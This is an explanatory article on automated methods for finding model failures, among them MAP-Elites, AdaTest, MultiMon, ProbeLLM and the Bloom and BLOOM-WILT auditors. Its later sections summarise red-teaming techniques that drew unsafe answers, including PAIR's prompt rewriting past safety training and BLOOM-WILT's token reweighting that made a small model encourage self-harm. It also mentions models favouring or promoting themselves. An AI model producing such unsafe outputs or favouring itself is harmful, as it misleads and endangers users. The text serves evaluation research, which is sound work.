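| 1 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

The method has an advantage over random testing with one to three inputs but does worse in most settings with five or more. A likely cause is that it chooses too many tests near the edges of the domain. A test near an edge has earlier tests on only one side, so it tends to be farther from them and get chosen, as 0.98 was in the worked example. With more inputs there are more edges, so the tests concentrate there and leave the middle thinly covered. Approximate distances don't explain the poor results, because with ten inputs the original method did worse than the faster one in 11 of the 21 settings.

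### Using the method on text

The time spent computing distances is less of a concern when testing a language model. The model may take seconds to produce one answer, and comparing two embeddings takes a tiny fraction of that, so even an unimproved version of the method could be practical. In their survey, Huang and colleagues recommend adaptive random testing when generating a test takes much less time than running it.

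Generating text can be the expensive part, though. In the SEA experiment on GPT-4o, writing the questions cost about four times as much as answering them. Having a language model write ten candidates and discarding nine would make that ratio ten times higher. The method makes more sense when the tester already has a large pool of inputs and has to choose which to run. Yoon and Feldt (2025) use it this way in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* to test prompt templates, which are fixed prompts with gaps for changing content. They choose new inputs using scores based on the existing tests and their pass/fail results. They report finding failures with smaller budgets and getting more varied outputs.

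Yoon and Feldt measure distance between strings of text, which can be misleading. In the survey's example, "2019-01-31" is closer by common string measures to "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24". But a program that checks dates should accept the first and third and reject the second, so the two most similar strings test different behaviour. The couch and lamp questions described earlier have the same problem, because a search that avoids near-duplicates by string distance would run one and skip the other.

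Embeddings reduce this problem, but they have hundreds of coordinates, so they bring back the problem shown in the table. Real questions probably vary in fewer directions than an embedding has coordinates, so the simulation results may not apply to them directly. Even so, the results give no reason to expect that picking the most distant embedding will beat a random choice.

Chen and colleagues suggest another way to measure how much two inputs differ. The tester lists the features that should affect the program's behaviour and divides each into a few values. The distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. In their example, a program recognises objects by shape, size and colour (red, blue or green). A light-red cube and a deep-red cube of the same size have a distance of zero, and a small red cube and a large blue pyramid have a distance of three. The tester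 has to know which features matter, but can then apply the method to any kind of input.

### Keeping the best test in each cell

If each feature has only a few values, the tester can list every combination in a table and look for a good test in each cell. Archive-based search, also called quality-diversity search, is based on this idea. Mouret and Clune (2015) described its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites*. The algorithm came from research on evolving robots and other designs.

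The tester starts with a few tests and their scores in a table called the archive. The search picks a stored test, makes a changed copy, scores the copy and works out which cell it belongs to. If the cell is empty, the search stores the copy there. Otherwise, the copy replaces the existing test only if it scores higher.

Suppose a tester classifies questions by subject and by misleading cue, and scores each question by how many times the target model fails it in ten runs. Four steps of the search might go as follows.

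| New test | Cell | Failures in 10 runs | Previous best in cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cars, nearness | 8 | none | stored |
| 2 | medicine, low cost | 3 | none | stored |
| 3 | cars, nearness | 6 | 8 | discarded |
| 4 | medicine, low cost | 5 | 3 | replaces test 2 |

Test 3 fails twice as often as test 2, but the search discards test 3 and keeps test 2 because it compares each test only with others in the same cell. Keeping the two highest-scoring tests overall would leave two questions about cars.

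The search moves away from known failures by modifying existing tests rather than at random. For example, the generator can rewrite the car-wash question for another cell, changing the subject but keeping whatever made it difficult. A weak test in one cell may also lead to a strong one in another. The method makes small changes, as a local search does, but keeps a result only if it beats what the archive already holds in that cell.

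In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied MAP-Elites to language models. One language model rewrote stored prompts to fit a chosen cell, and another compared the target model's response to the new prompt with its response to the prompt already in that cell. They used the method mainly to find prompts that led models to give unsafe answers, and reported success rates above 90% on every model they tested. They also used it to find ordinary questions that a model answered wrongly, sorted by features such as topic and question length. The tested models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the error rates of current ones.

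A successor, *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), keeps many prompts in each cell instead of one. The paper reports an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models on a standard set of safety tests. For one small model, RainbowPlus returned 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with 100 from the earlier method. That difference mostly reflects the storage rule, because a 10 by 10 archive with one prompt per cell can hold only 100, however many the search tries. The larger collection may be more useful for training, but it doesn't show that the search found a hundred times as many failure modes.

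The original MAP-Elites rule keeps only the highest-scoring test in each cell, so it can lose a failure mode when two unrelated ones fall into the same cell. Keeping several tests per cell helps with this. A poor choice of features is harder to fix. If the tester sorts questions by subject and length, but the model fails whenever a question contains a negative, the same failure mode will fill many cells and make the results look more diverse than they are. A full archive means the search found a test for every cell, but it may still have missed some failure modes.

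### Rewarding novelty

Other methods use no table and train the generator to look for new failures. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a test and gets a reward if the target model fails. Training then makes the generator more likely to write tests like those that received high rewards.

Left alone, this process tends to collapse onto one kind of failure. Suppose the generator can write car questions, which fail 90% of the time, or medicine questions, which fail 60% of the time. If it writes car questions with probability *p*, its average reward is

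0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p,

which is highest when *p* is 1. Training pushes the generator to stop writing medicine questions altogether, even though they fail more often than not. If the two kinds fail equally often, the generator can still settle on whichever it found first, since practice makes it better at writing that kind.

A novelty reward changes the calculation by paying extra for tests that differ from earlier ones. A simple version is

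reward = failure + λ × novelty,

where failure is 1 or 0, novelty is 1 minus the highest similarity to any earlier test, and λ sets how much novelty is worth. In the next table, the generator has already written many car questions, and the third test is random nonsense that the target handles correctly.

| Test | Chance of failure | Novelty | Average reward, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
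| Another car question | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| First medicine question | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Random nonsense | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The car question scores highest when λ is 0, and the medicine question scores highest when λ is 1. When λ is 3, the generator gets the highest reward by writing nonsense, so a tester who wants to prevent collapse also has to keep novelty from dominating the objective.

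Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They rewarded prompts for differing from earlier ones in wording and in meaning, as measured by embeddings, and found more varied failures than with the failure reward alone. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a language model list many kinds of failure, then trained a generator to find examples of each. The reward depended on whether a test produced the particular failure it was meant to find, so the generator couldn't earn it by repeating its easiest success for every kind. They also rewarded the generator for varying its approach between attempts.

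In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) prevent collapse by regularly retraining the target model on the failures found so far, rather than relying only on a measure of similarity. Once the target handles those cases, the generator gets no reward for repeating them and has to look elsewhere.

Their evaluation also comes closer than similarity scores to measuring distinct failure modes. They measure how often tests from one search still make a target fail after it has been retrained on tests from another. If both searches had found the same weaknesses, retraining on one set should largely block the other. They report a cross-attack success rate of 31.28%, up from 0.07% for the strongest earlier method, with 6% more computing. However, the tester must retrain the target, which rules out models available only through a paid interface. The search also tests a changed model,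 so some of the later failures may be side effects of the retraining.

Novelty rewards based on similarity work with more models, but they reward any change the measure can detect. A question about whether to take a passport to a passport office is far from the car-wash question in both wording and subject. If the model fails both because it overlooks that an object has to be at the destination, the search earns a novelty reward for finding the same failure mode again.

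## The case for describing the failure and testing the description

A tester who has written the failure down as "overlooks that an object has to be at the destination" can see that the passport question and the car-wash question are both examples of it.

The program that fails on scattered multiples of 4 is a simpler case. The description "fails when both numbers are multiples of 4" covers every failure, but it also fits 25 inputs with Y = 0, which pass because adding or subtracting zero gives the same result. A tester who ran a few dozen inputs that fit the description would probably find one that passes and could then correct the description.

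A description of a failure can help a tester find failures on very different inputs, and it can also turn out to be wrong. If an image generator "ignores quantifiers", for example, it should draw much the same picture for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", and do likewise for many other pairs of prompts that mention neither shelves nor books. If it draws new pairs correctly, the tester has to change the description or abandon it.

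### From one failure to a tested description

The tester collects some failures, proposes a sentence that covers them, and writes or retrieves new inputs that fit the sentence. The yield on these new inputs then determines whether the tester keeps the description, refines it or discards it. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, give a condition for keeping one:

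P(failure | input fits the description) ≫ P(failure).

The right-hand side matters because a yield of 30% means little if the target fails on 30% of all inputs.

Suppose the tester has found only the car-wash failure, has three candidate descriptions of it, and is testing a target model that fails on 10% of ordinary questions. For each description, the tester writes ten new questions that fit that description but not the other two.

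| Description | A question that fits only this description | Failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends walking to any place nearby | Whether to walk or drive to a pharmacy 50 metres away with a broken ankle | 1 |
| Gets questions about cars wrong | How often to change a car's oil | 1 |
| Overlooks that an object has to be at the destination | Whether to take the old passport along to the passport office | 7 |

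If a description covered inputs that fail at least half the time, ten independent tests would give at most one failure about 1% of the time, so the tester can drop the first two descriptions. At the ordinary failure rate of 10%, seven failures in ten tests would occur less than once in 100,000 tries, so the tester keeps the third. If the three questions the model passed all named the object twice, the tester could narrow the description to objects that a question mentions only in passing, then write ten more questions.

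### A language model writes the tests and a person sorts them

People can judge tests faster than they can write them. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) therefore introduces AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to write the tests.

The tester opens a topic, a folder of a few tests with a name such as "Immigration". Each test pairs an input with an expectation. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative, should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. AdaTest puts seven tests from the topic into a prompt for GPT-3 and tends to place those with the highest failure scores last, where they influence the output most. It typically samples 25 to 150 completions as new tests, runs them on the target model and sorts them by how badly the model did. The tester looks only at the top few, rejects the invalid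 ones and files the rest. AdaTest then uses the accepted tests to build the next prompt.

In one session, the search moved from a test that a commercial Microsoft sentiment classifier passed easily to one that it clearly failed. The classifier's confidence that the text was positive was 0 for "This is not good". Over the following suggestions, it rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", then 0.6 for a sentence about Thai escargot, and finally 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

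Ten people with a background in machine learning compared AdaTest with CheckList, an earlier tool that builds tests from templates. They had eight minutes per task to find failures in the sentiment classifier or in GPT-2's sentence completions. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would call toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface in which they wrote every test themselves. These participants always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

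Both studies counted failures per minute. The first excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates, but it still didn't count failure modes. The models tested in both studies, like those tested with the other tools from 2022 and 2023, are several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the search methods than about how often current models fail.

The expert study also shows that a tester can discard a good description too early if the tests are too easy. Earlier CheckList tests of the same classifier covered negated positive statements, and the classifier passed them all. Participants in the AdaTest study then found many failures on the same topic, including "I didn't think the food was that good", which the classifier called positive.

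Descriptions also carry over to other models better than individual failing inputs do. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the immigration tests collected for Microsoft's classifier on Google's classifier, it passed them all. After one more round of suggestions on the same topic, it labeled "I am an immigrant myself" negative. A tester who had kept only the old failing sentences would have concluded that Google's model had no such problem.

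*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) argues that AdaTest gives people too little control. GPT-3 writes more tests similar to the ones in its prompt, but the tester can't see in what way they are meant to be similar or ask for something else. The paper's version, AdaTest++, adds a box where the tester can type a request such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also shows the topics as a tree, with counts of passing and failing tests, and has a "Not Sure" label for outputs that are hard to judge.

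Testers can write and refine a description in the box. One expert asked for clearly positive and clearly negative statements, found no failures, and changed the request to "slightly positive". Another asked for statements that are negative overall but contain positive words. In later sessions, industry practitioners used the tool on GPT-3 and Microsoft's classifier and found failures in 26 topics across the two tasks. The researchers observed them thinking aloud, so the number shows the range of what they found and not a gain over the original AdaTest.

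### Retrieving images that fit a description

For images, Gao and colleagues replaced the generator with a search engine. Their tool, AdaVision, uses CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space, so a description can be compared directly with images. The tester types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves the closest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. The tester then marks some of them as passed, failed or off-topic.

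The next query combines the words with the failures. AdaVision takes up to three images from the topic, preferring those that failed, and averages their embeddings with random weights to get one embedding *a*. With *b* as the embedding of the description and α as the angle between the two, the new query is

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) · a + sin(λα) · b] / sin α,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the tool searches for images like the earlier failures, at λ = 1 it searches for the words alone, and values in between mix the two. GPT-3 also suggests new topics, using prompts that ask, for instance, what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see.

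Forty people with graduate training in machine learning tested three strong models of the time: an image classifier, an object detector and a caption writer. Each person did one round with the full tool and one with a reduced version that only retrieved images by description. They found nearly twice as many failing images with the full tool as with the reduced version. They moved to a new topic after eight to ten failures, so a single topic could not dominate the count. Twelve people found two or more failing topics with the full tool, compared with one person using the reduced version. One such topic was stop signs partly covered by snow, which the detector missed.

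These results support combining methods more than they support using description alone. The reduced version also let people search by description, and it did worse. A separate test on 12 broad topics varied only whether the query included earlier failures, and including them again found more failures. The words kept the search on stop signs, and similarity to earlier failures led it to the kind of stop sign that the detector missed. Even so, 28 of the 40 people found fewer than two failing topics with the full tool. The topics they found had failure rates two to three times those of groups from an automatic clustering method.

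### Letting the failures suggest the description

AdaTest and AdaVision both start from a topic that someone has chosen, whereas MultiMon starts from failures that no one has labelled. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presents MultiMon, which was built to test CLIP's text encoder. Many image generators of that period passed the user's text through this encoder before drawing anything. If two sentences with different meanings get nearly the same embedding, the generator will draw nearly the same picture for both, and at least one picture must be wrong.

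MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. Among the pairs that a second embedding model rates as clearly different, it keeps the 150 that CLIP rates most similar. GPT-4 reads these pairs and describes what CLIP seems to miss, such as negation. For each description, it then writes new pairs that fit, 82 in the main experiment. The yield is the share of these new pairs that CLIP also encodes too similarly.

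GPT-4 produced 14 descriptions this way. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs succeeded, and for seven, at least three-quarters did. Success here means similar embeddings, so Tong and colleagues also checked for wrong pictures. They judged images from four generators without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% when the same process started from random pairs of sentences instead of pairs that CLIP confuses.

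Both runs used the same steps after the first, so the gain came from showing GPT-4 real failures. Tong and colleagues also asked language models to name CLIP's weaknesses without showing them examples. The models named only two of the 14, and their descriptions had an average yield of 29.3%. Given a set of failures, language models can therefore recognise a pattern that they would not have guessed.

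### How many descriptions survive fresh tests

MultiMon's descriptions summarised 150 failures of a single encoder, and most were also accurate for new pairs, which is an unusually good result. In later studies, where each description was often based on less evidence, most or many descriptions failed.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of why AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools, fail. Suppose an agent calculates a total but stops before saving the report. A language model proposes an explanation, in this case that the agent omits delivering its result. The model then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, such as using a database query instead of a spreadsheet. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the error recurs.

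Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had fewer than three siblings, too few for a verdict. That leaves 94.

| Result on the sibling tasks | Explanations | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|---|
| The error came back in none | 48 | 51% |
| In some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 28% |
| In at least two-thirds | 20 | 21% |

The tester could have reported each of these explanations as a weakness of the agent, since each came with a real failure, but half never predicted another one. With only three siblings, though, the test can miss real patterns. An error that recurs in half of all siblings has a 12.5% chance of appearing in none of the three.

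Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, checked patterns that automated methods had reported about language models and image generators. One task was to find when an image generator draws too many cats of a certain colour. They tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 fresh queries and estimated the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported patterns that are false. The rate ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 1 across the methods. None of these methods ran a statistical test, and a language model decided when the evidence was good enough.

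Madras and colleagues first tried spending half the queries on proposing patterns and half on testing them with new inputs, then reporting only the patterns with strong evidence. This brought the false discovery rate close to their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. The tasks mostly concerned habits, such as drawing right-handed people, so the exact rates may not apply to failures. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for the way their system wrote its prompts, and new tests from the same generator cannot reveal that.

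### Automated auditors

Since 2025, language models have carried out most of the loop. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) introduced *task elicitation*, in which one model predicts where another will fail, writes questions to test the prediction, and groups the questions that expose failures under plain-language descriptions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Bloom that starts one step later, with a description supplied by a researcher. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). First, an auditor model works out what the description means and how the behaviour might show itself. Second, it invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out. Third, it plays the user, and any tools the scenario needs, in a conversation with the target. Fourth, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The *elicitation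 rate* is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues applied Bloom to 16 models and four behaviours, including a model's tendency to favour itself when judging options. They ran each 100-conversation test three times. The elicitation rate measures the search's yield, not the model's failure rate, because the auditor writes scenarios to produce the behaviour.

In a test on ten versions of Claude models that had secret instructions to behave oddly, Bloom gave nine of them clearly higher scores than the same models without the instructions. The exception was the version instructed to promote itself, because the unaltered model already did so about as often. On 40 conversations, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

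The score also depends on the auditor. For one odd trait, growing more and more peppy, the altered and normal models' scores differed by only one point when GPT-5 was the auditor, but by about six with other auditors. A low score can therefore reflect a weak auditor rather than a well-behaved target.

Bloom writes its scenarios and runs them, but a scenario that fails to bring out the behaviour has no effect on the next. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds feedback within each scenario. Its auditor holds several conversations per scenario and uses the scores of earlier ones to revise its opening message and strategy. The method also reweights the target's choice of each next token, favouring tokens that are likely both when the target runs normally and when it is instructed to show the behaviour.

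The main experiment tested methods for making Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, encourage self-harm in 100 scenarios. The score is the judge's average rating as a percentage of the maximum. Every method except the first used the same computing time.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Bloom, several conversations, keeping the best | 51.0% |
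| Revised strategy only | 66.2% |
| Reweighted outputs only | 99.5% |
| Both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100.0% |

The table shows two kinds of gain. Learning from scored conversations, the refining step of the loop, raised the score by about 15 points over trying several times. Reweighting raised it by 48 points, but that changes how the target produces its answers and doesn't help the auditor find better questions. It also requires access to the target's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

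Across four small models and eight behaviours, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations. On three harmful behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under Bloom, but the two looked equally unsafe under BLOOM-WILT. These scores measure what a model can produce, not how often it does so. In six combinations that Skapars and Manino examined, matching the score of one reweighted reply took 11 to 898 ordinary replies, with a median of 48.5.

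### Failures that no one has put into words

Skapars and Manino acknowledge that a scenario their auditor cannot come up with "goes unaudited". This limit applies to every method that relies on a description, and MultiMon's results give some idea of its size. Given the same collections of sentences, GPT-4 described 14 failures, an early Claude model 11 and GPT-3.5 eight, so the weaker models failed to describe some failures that were present in the data.

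Some failures may have no short description. If a tester can't say what the failing phrasings of the flat-tyre question have in common, they have no description to test, but they can still search close to the failure by trying more paraphrases.

A more basic objection is that an auditor who finds a behaviour someone has already named hasn't discovered anything. One of the eight behaviours in the BLOOM-WILT experiments was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. The auditor could look for it because OpenAI had already described it in ChatGPT. Probably no one would have put goblins on a list of behaviours to test before a model started mentioning them.

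This objection is strongest against Bloom, which starts from a description, and Gupta and colleagues largely accept it. They present Bloom as a way to measure a known behaviour, and recommend first looking for unknown ones with Petri, another Anthropic tool, which explores a model's behaviour more broadly. The objection applies much less to MultiMon, which derived its descriptions from unsorted failures. But MultiMon could still describe only what its collection contained. It found confusion about time only in a set of image captions, and confusion about numbers only in another set of sentences.

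The usual reply is that people can steer the search towards what the describer would miss. Tong and colleagues restricted MultiMon to sentences relevant to self-driving cars and got five descriptions, four with yields above 95%. People also have knowledge that the generator lacks. In the AdaTest study of political statements, other raters accepted participants' tests twice as often when the participants wrote from their own political viewpoint as when they wrote from the opposing one.

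However, steering helps most when the person already suspects where the model fails. One AdaTest++ expert tried sentences with negation because earlier research had found that models handle them badly. Automated auditors also depend on what people give them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested how much the target's scores changed when Petri auditors had different resources, such as a codebase or sample conversations, and concluded that the results can be sensitive to this context.

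*Hodoscope* (2026) tries to find behaviours without naming them first. It breaks an agent's work into single actions, summarises each one, and places the summaries on a map by their embeddings. It can then compare two agents and show the actions that are typical of one and rare in the other to a human reviewer, who decides whether they are a problem. This can reveal a behaviour no one thought to look for, but a failure that both agents share won't stand out.

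## How to divide a test budget between known and new failures

In the earlier example, a tester with 20 tests left could expect either 18 more car-wash failures from nearby tests or one failure from distant tests. Even if that one failure is sure to belong to a new mode, the better choice depends on the tester's aim. Someone collecting examples to retrain the model wants the 18 failures, while someone listing the model's problems for its developers wants the new mode. ProbeLLM's formula counts at most *m* failures per mode, so *m* can be set to suit either aim. With *m* = 1, the car-wash mode has already reached its limit, so 20 nearby tests add nothing to the score and 20 distant ones add 1. With *m* = 20, the nearby tests add 18 and the distant ones still add 1.

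### How the cap changes the split

With a larger budget, the tester can search far from known failures until they find a new mode, search around it until they reach the cap of m failures, and then repeat the process. On average, finding a mode takes 20 distant tests, and reaching the cap takes another (m − 1)/0.9 nearby tests, because the first failure already counts and one in ten nearby tests passes.

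| Cap *m* | Distant tests per mode | Nearby tests per mode | Share of budget spent far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 20 | 20 | 21.1 | 49% |
| 100 | 20 | 110 | 15% |

The split also depends on how often distant tests fail. If half of them failed, finding a new mode would take only two tests, and the share of distant tests at a cap of 5 would fall from 82% to 31%. A fixed rule such as "half near, half far" can therefore suit one model but not another, even if the tester's aim stays the same.

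This calculation assumes that the tester knows both failure rates in advance and can tell at once which mode a failure belongs to. The methods below estimate the failure rates as they go, but most of them have no good way to identify a failure's mode.

### Confident errors in classifiers

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied the problem for classifiers in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They looked for "unknown unknowns", inputs that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In their example, the training photos show black dogs and white or brown cats. The classifier can separate these photos by colour alone, so it confidently calls a white dog a cat.

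The tester has a pile of inputs that the classifier has confidently put in one class, such as "cat", and can ask a person to check a limited number of them. The method first divides the pile into parts, each holding inputs with similar features and confidence scores. It then treats choosing a part to test as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines without knowing which pays best. The method tests each part once, then always picks the part with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for parts with few tests.

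A part can run out of errors because the tester never checks the same input twice, so the method gives older results less weight as the part empties. If a part had 40 unchecked inputs when a result was recorded and has 30 now, that result has a weight of 30/40, or 0.75.

On a set of cat and dog photos, the search kept returning to white chihuahuas, which were missing from the training data, until none were left. It tested fewer white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. On these photos, it came closer to the best possible total reward than any other selection rule Lakkaraju and colleagues tried.

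In Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, each error earned one point, minus a small penalty for checking it, even if it closely resembled errors already found. Apart from that penalty, this is ProbeLLM's formula without a cap. Lakkaraju and colleagues recognized that this rewarded repetition and suggested that later versions could lower the value of a type of error once the tester had enough examples of it.

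In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) tested bandit policies on their version of the cat and dog photos. Most of the first five errors found by the best policy were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. Once a bandit finds a part of the data with many errors, it tends to keep sampling there, which leaves less of the budget for finding new kinds of failure.

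Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how well it covers all the inputs. The value of a set is

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q),

where the sum runs over all inputs *x* in the pile, c(x) is the classifier's confidence on *x*, and the maximum is the similarity between *x* and the closest error *q* found so far.

Suppose the pile holds three photos of tabbies and three of black cats, all with confidence 1. Photos of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, photos of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1, and each photo has a similarity of 1 to itself. The first tabby error is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.1. A second tabby error adds only 0.1, because it raises that photo's similarity from 0.9 to 1, while finding a black cat error instead adds 2.5. The bandit's reward would be the same for either second error.

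The method multiplies each input's estimated chance of being an error by the coverage it would add, then tests the input with the highest result. Across four datasets, it scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on the coverage measure. It reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search given the locations of all the errors in advance.

The comparison uses the measure that the coverage method was built to maximise, and Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the bandit had a different goal. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a more serious problem when they repeated the test on 1,000 random samples from each dataset, with 100 checks per sample. Contrary to Bansal and Weld's results, simply checking the inputs on which the classifier was least confident gave a higher coverage score than the coverage method on all four datasets.

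Maurer and Bennette blame the formula, which gives an error a higher score for being close to inputs on which the classifier is confident, even if the classifier was unsure about the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many easy, low-confidence errors. So a method can spread its failures over the input space and still miss the kind of failure the tester cares about.

They compared the methods again by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the classifier's confidence. For example, 100 inputs with 90% confidence should contain about ten errors, so finding 16 gives a ratio of 1.6. All the methods did about equally well on two of the datasets. On the cat and dog photos, a new method by Maurer and Bennette had a median ratio 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of the bandit. This measure is fairer than any one method's own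 score, but it doesn't count distinct failure modes.

### Two search trees

ProbeLLM (Huang et al., ICML 2026) applies the same idea to questions for language models. Because it has to generate inputs as well as choose them, it organises them in trees instead of dividing up a fixed set.

The program first runs questions from an existing benchmark until it finds a set number of failures. Each failure becomes a starting point in two trees. The broad tree, which the paper calls Macro, moves new questions to other topics, while the local tree, called Micro, keeps them close to the question they came from. Each node stores a question the target model has already answered, along with the reference answer, the model's answer and the verdict.

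Each node *v* also has two counts. N(v) is the number of questions the program has written starting from that node or from one below it. E(v) is the number of those questions the model failed. The ratio E(v)/N(v) estimates how likely the model is to fail the next question from that part of the tree.

To decide where to write the next question, the program gives each child *v* of a node *u* the score

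score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β · √(log N(u) / N(v)).

This is an *upper confidence bound* rule. The left-hand term favours children that have produced many failures, and the right-hand term, weighted by β, favours children that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose a node has been the starting point or a stop on the way 12 times. Six of the ten questions from child A failed, and so did one of the two from child B. The natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.485, so the scores are

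A: 0.6 + β · √(2.485/10) = 0.6 + 0.498β

B: 0.5 + β · √(2.485/2) = 0.5 + 1.115β.

The program tries B once β exceeds 0.1/0.616, or about 0.16, because two questions are too few to judge B by. At lower values of β, it stays with A because of A's higher failure rate.

With β = 0.3, the program picks B. It writes a new question from B, runs it on the target model and updates the counts, so the next choice depends on the result.

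| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new question | 0.75 | 0.83 | B |
| The model fails it (B now 2 of 3) | 0.75 | 0.94 | B |
| The model passes it (B now 1 of 3) | 0.75 | 0.61 | A |

The program uses the same rule to choose between the two trees, then moves down the chosen tree until it reaches a node with room for another child. After each test, it adds 1 to N for every node along the path. If the model failed, it also adds 1 to E for each of those nodes.

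The trees also use different generators. For the broad tree, the program embeds the questions tested so far, groups them into clusters and takes the question nearest the centre of each cluster. It then prompts a language model with these questions to write one on a different topic. For the local tree, the language model gets a single question and changes a detail, such as a name or a property. In both trees, the language model can run Python code or search the web to write the question and check the reference answer.

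### What the selection rule rewards

The selection rule has no cap, so it counts the hundredth failure in a mode the same as the first. New modes come mainly from the broad generator's instruction to change the topic, and the rule doesn't reward the program for finding them.

In the example at the start of this section, the rule could give the broad tree far too few tests. If local questions fail 90% of the time and broad ones 5%, then with β = 1 the broad tree would get only about four of the first 100 tests, while a tester with a cap of 5 would want it to get about 82. A higher β would move the split towards half and half, whether or not the broad questions were finding new modes.

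The paper's mathematical guarantee has the same limit because it concerns only yield. As the number of tests grows, the search's average failure rate is guaranteed to approach the highest rate available anywhere in the search space. A search that found one topic on which the model always failed, and then tested only that topic, would satisfy this guarantee.

The paper also argues that a local search can be short, because if variations on a failing question often fail too, a few of them will almost certainly produce another failure. If each variation independently fails half the time, at least one of five will fail 97% of the time. This supports a low cap on variations when a tester only wants to know whether a failure recurs. But one more failure shows only that the original wasn't isolated, and variations written by the same generator may not be independent.

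### Error rates, baselines and costs

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 tests for each of five seed benchmarks. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers. The table gives the share of generated questions that each of four of the models failed.

| Seed benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
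| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 90% | 62% | 46% | 32% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75% | 59% | 41% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78% | 54% | 43% | 40% |

This table includes the highest and lowest rates among all 12 models, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP and 31% for GPT-oss-20b on SuperGLUE. In a separate comparison on four of the benchmarks, GPT-5.2 itself failed an average of 29% of the questions, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5. So the search can still find failures in a model from December 2025, although newer models have come out since.

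These yields depend on the generator as well as the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% of those written by the older Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's questions may have been harder, or more of them may have had wrong reference answers.

Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target and GPT-5.2 as the generator. AutoDetect groups a model's poor answers into topics and writes harder questions about each. PAIR, designed to get past a model's safety training, repeatedly rewrites a prompt using a judge's score of the last answer.

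| Seed benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

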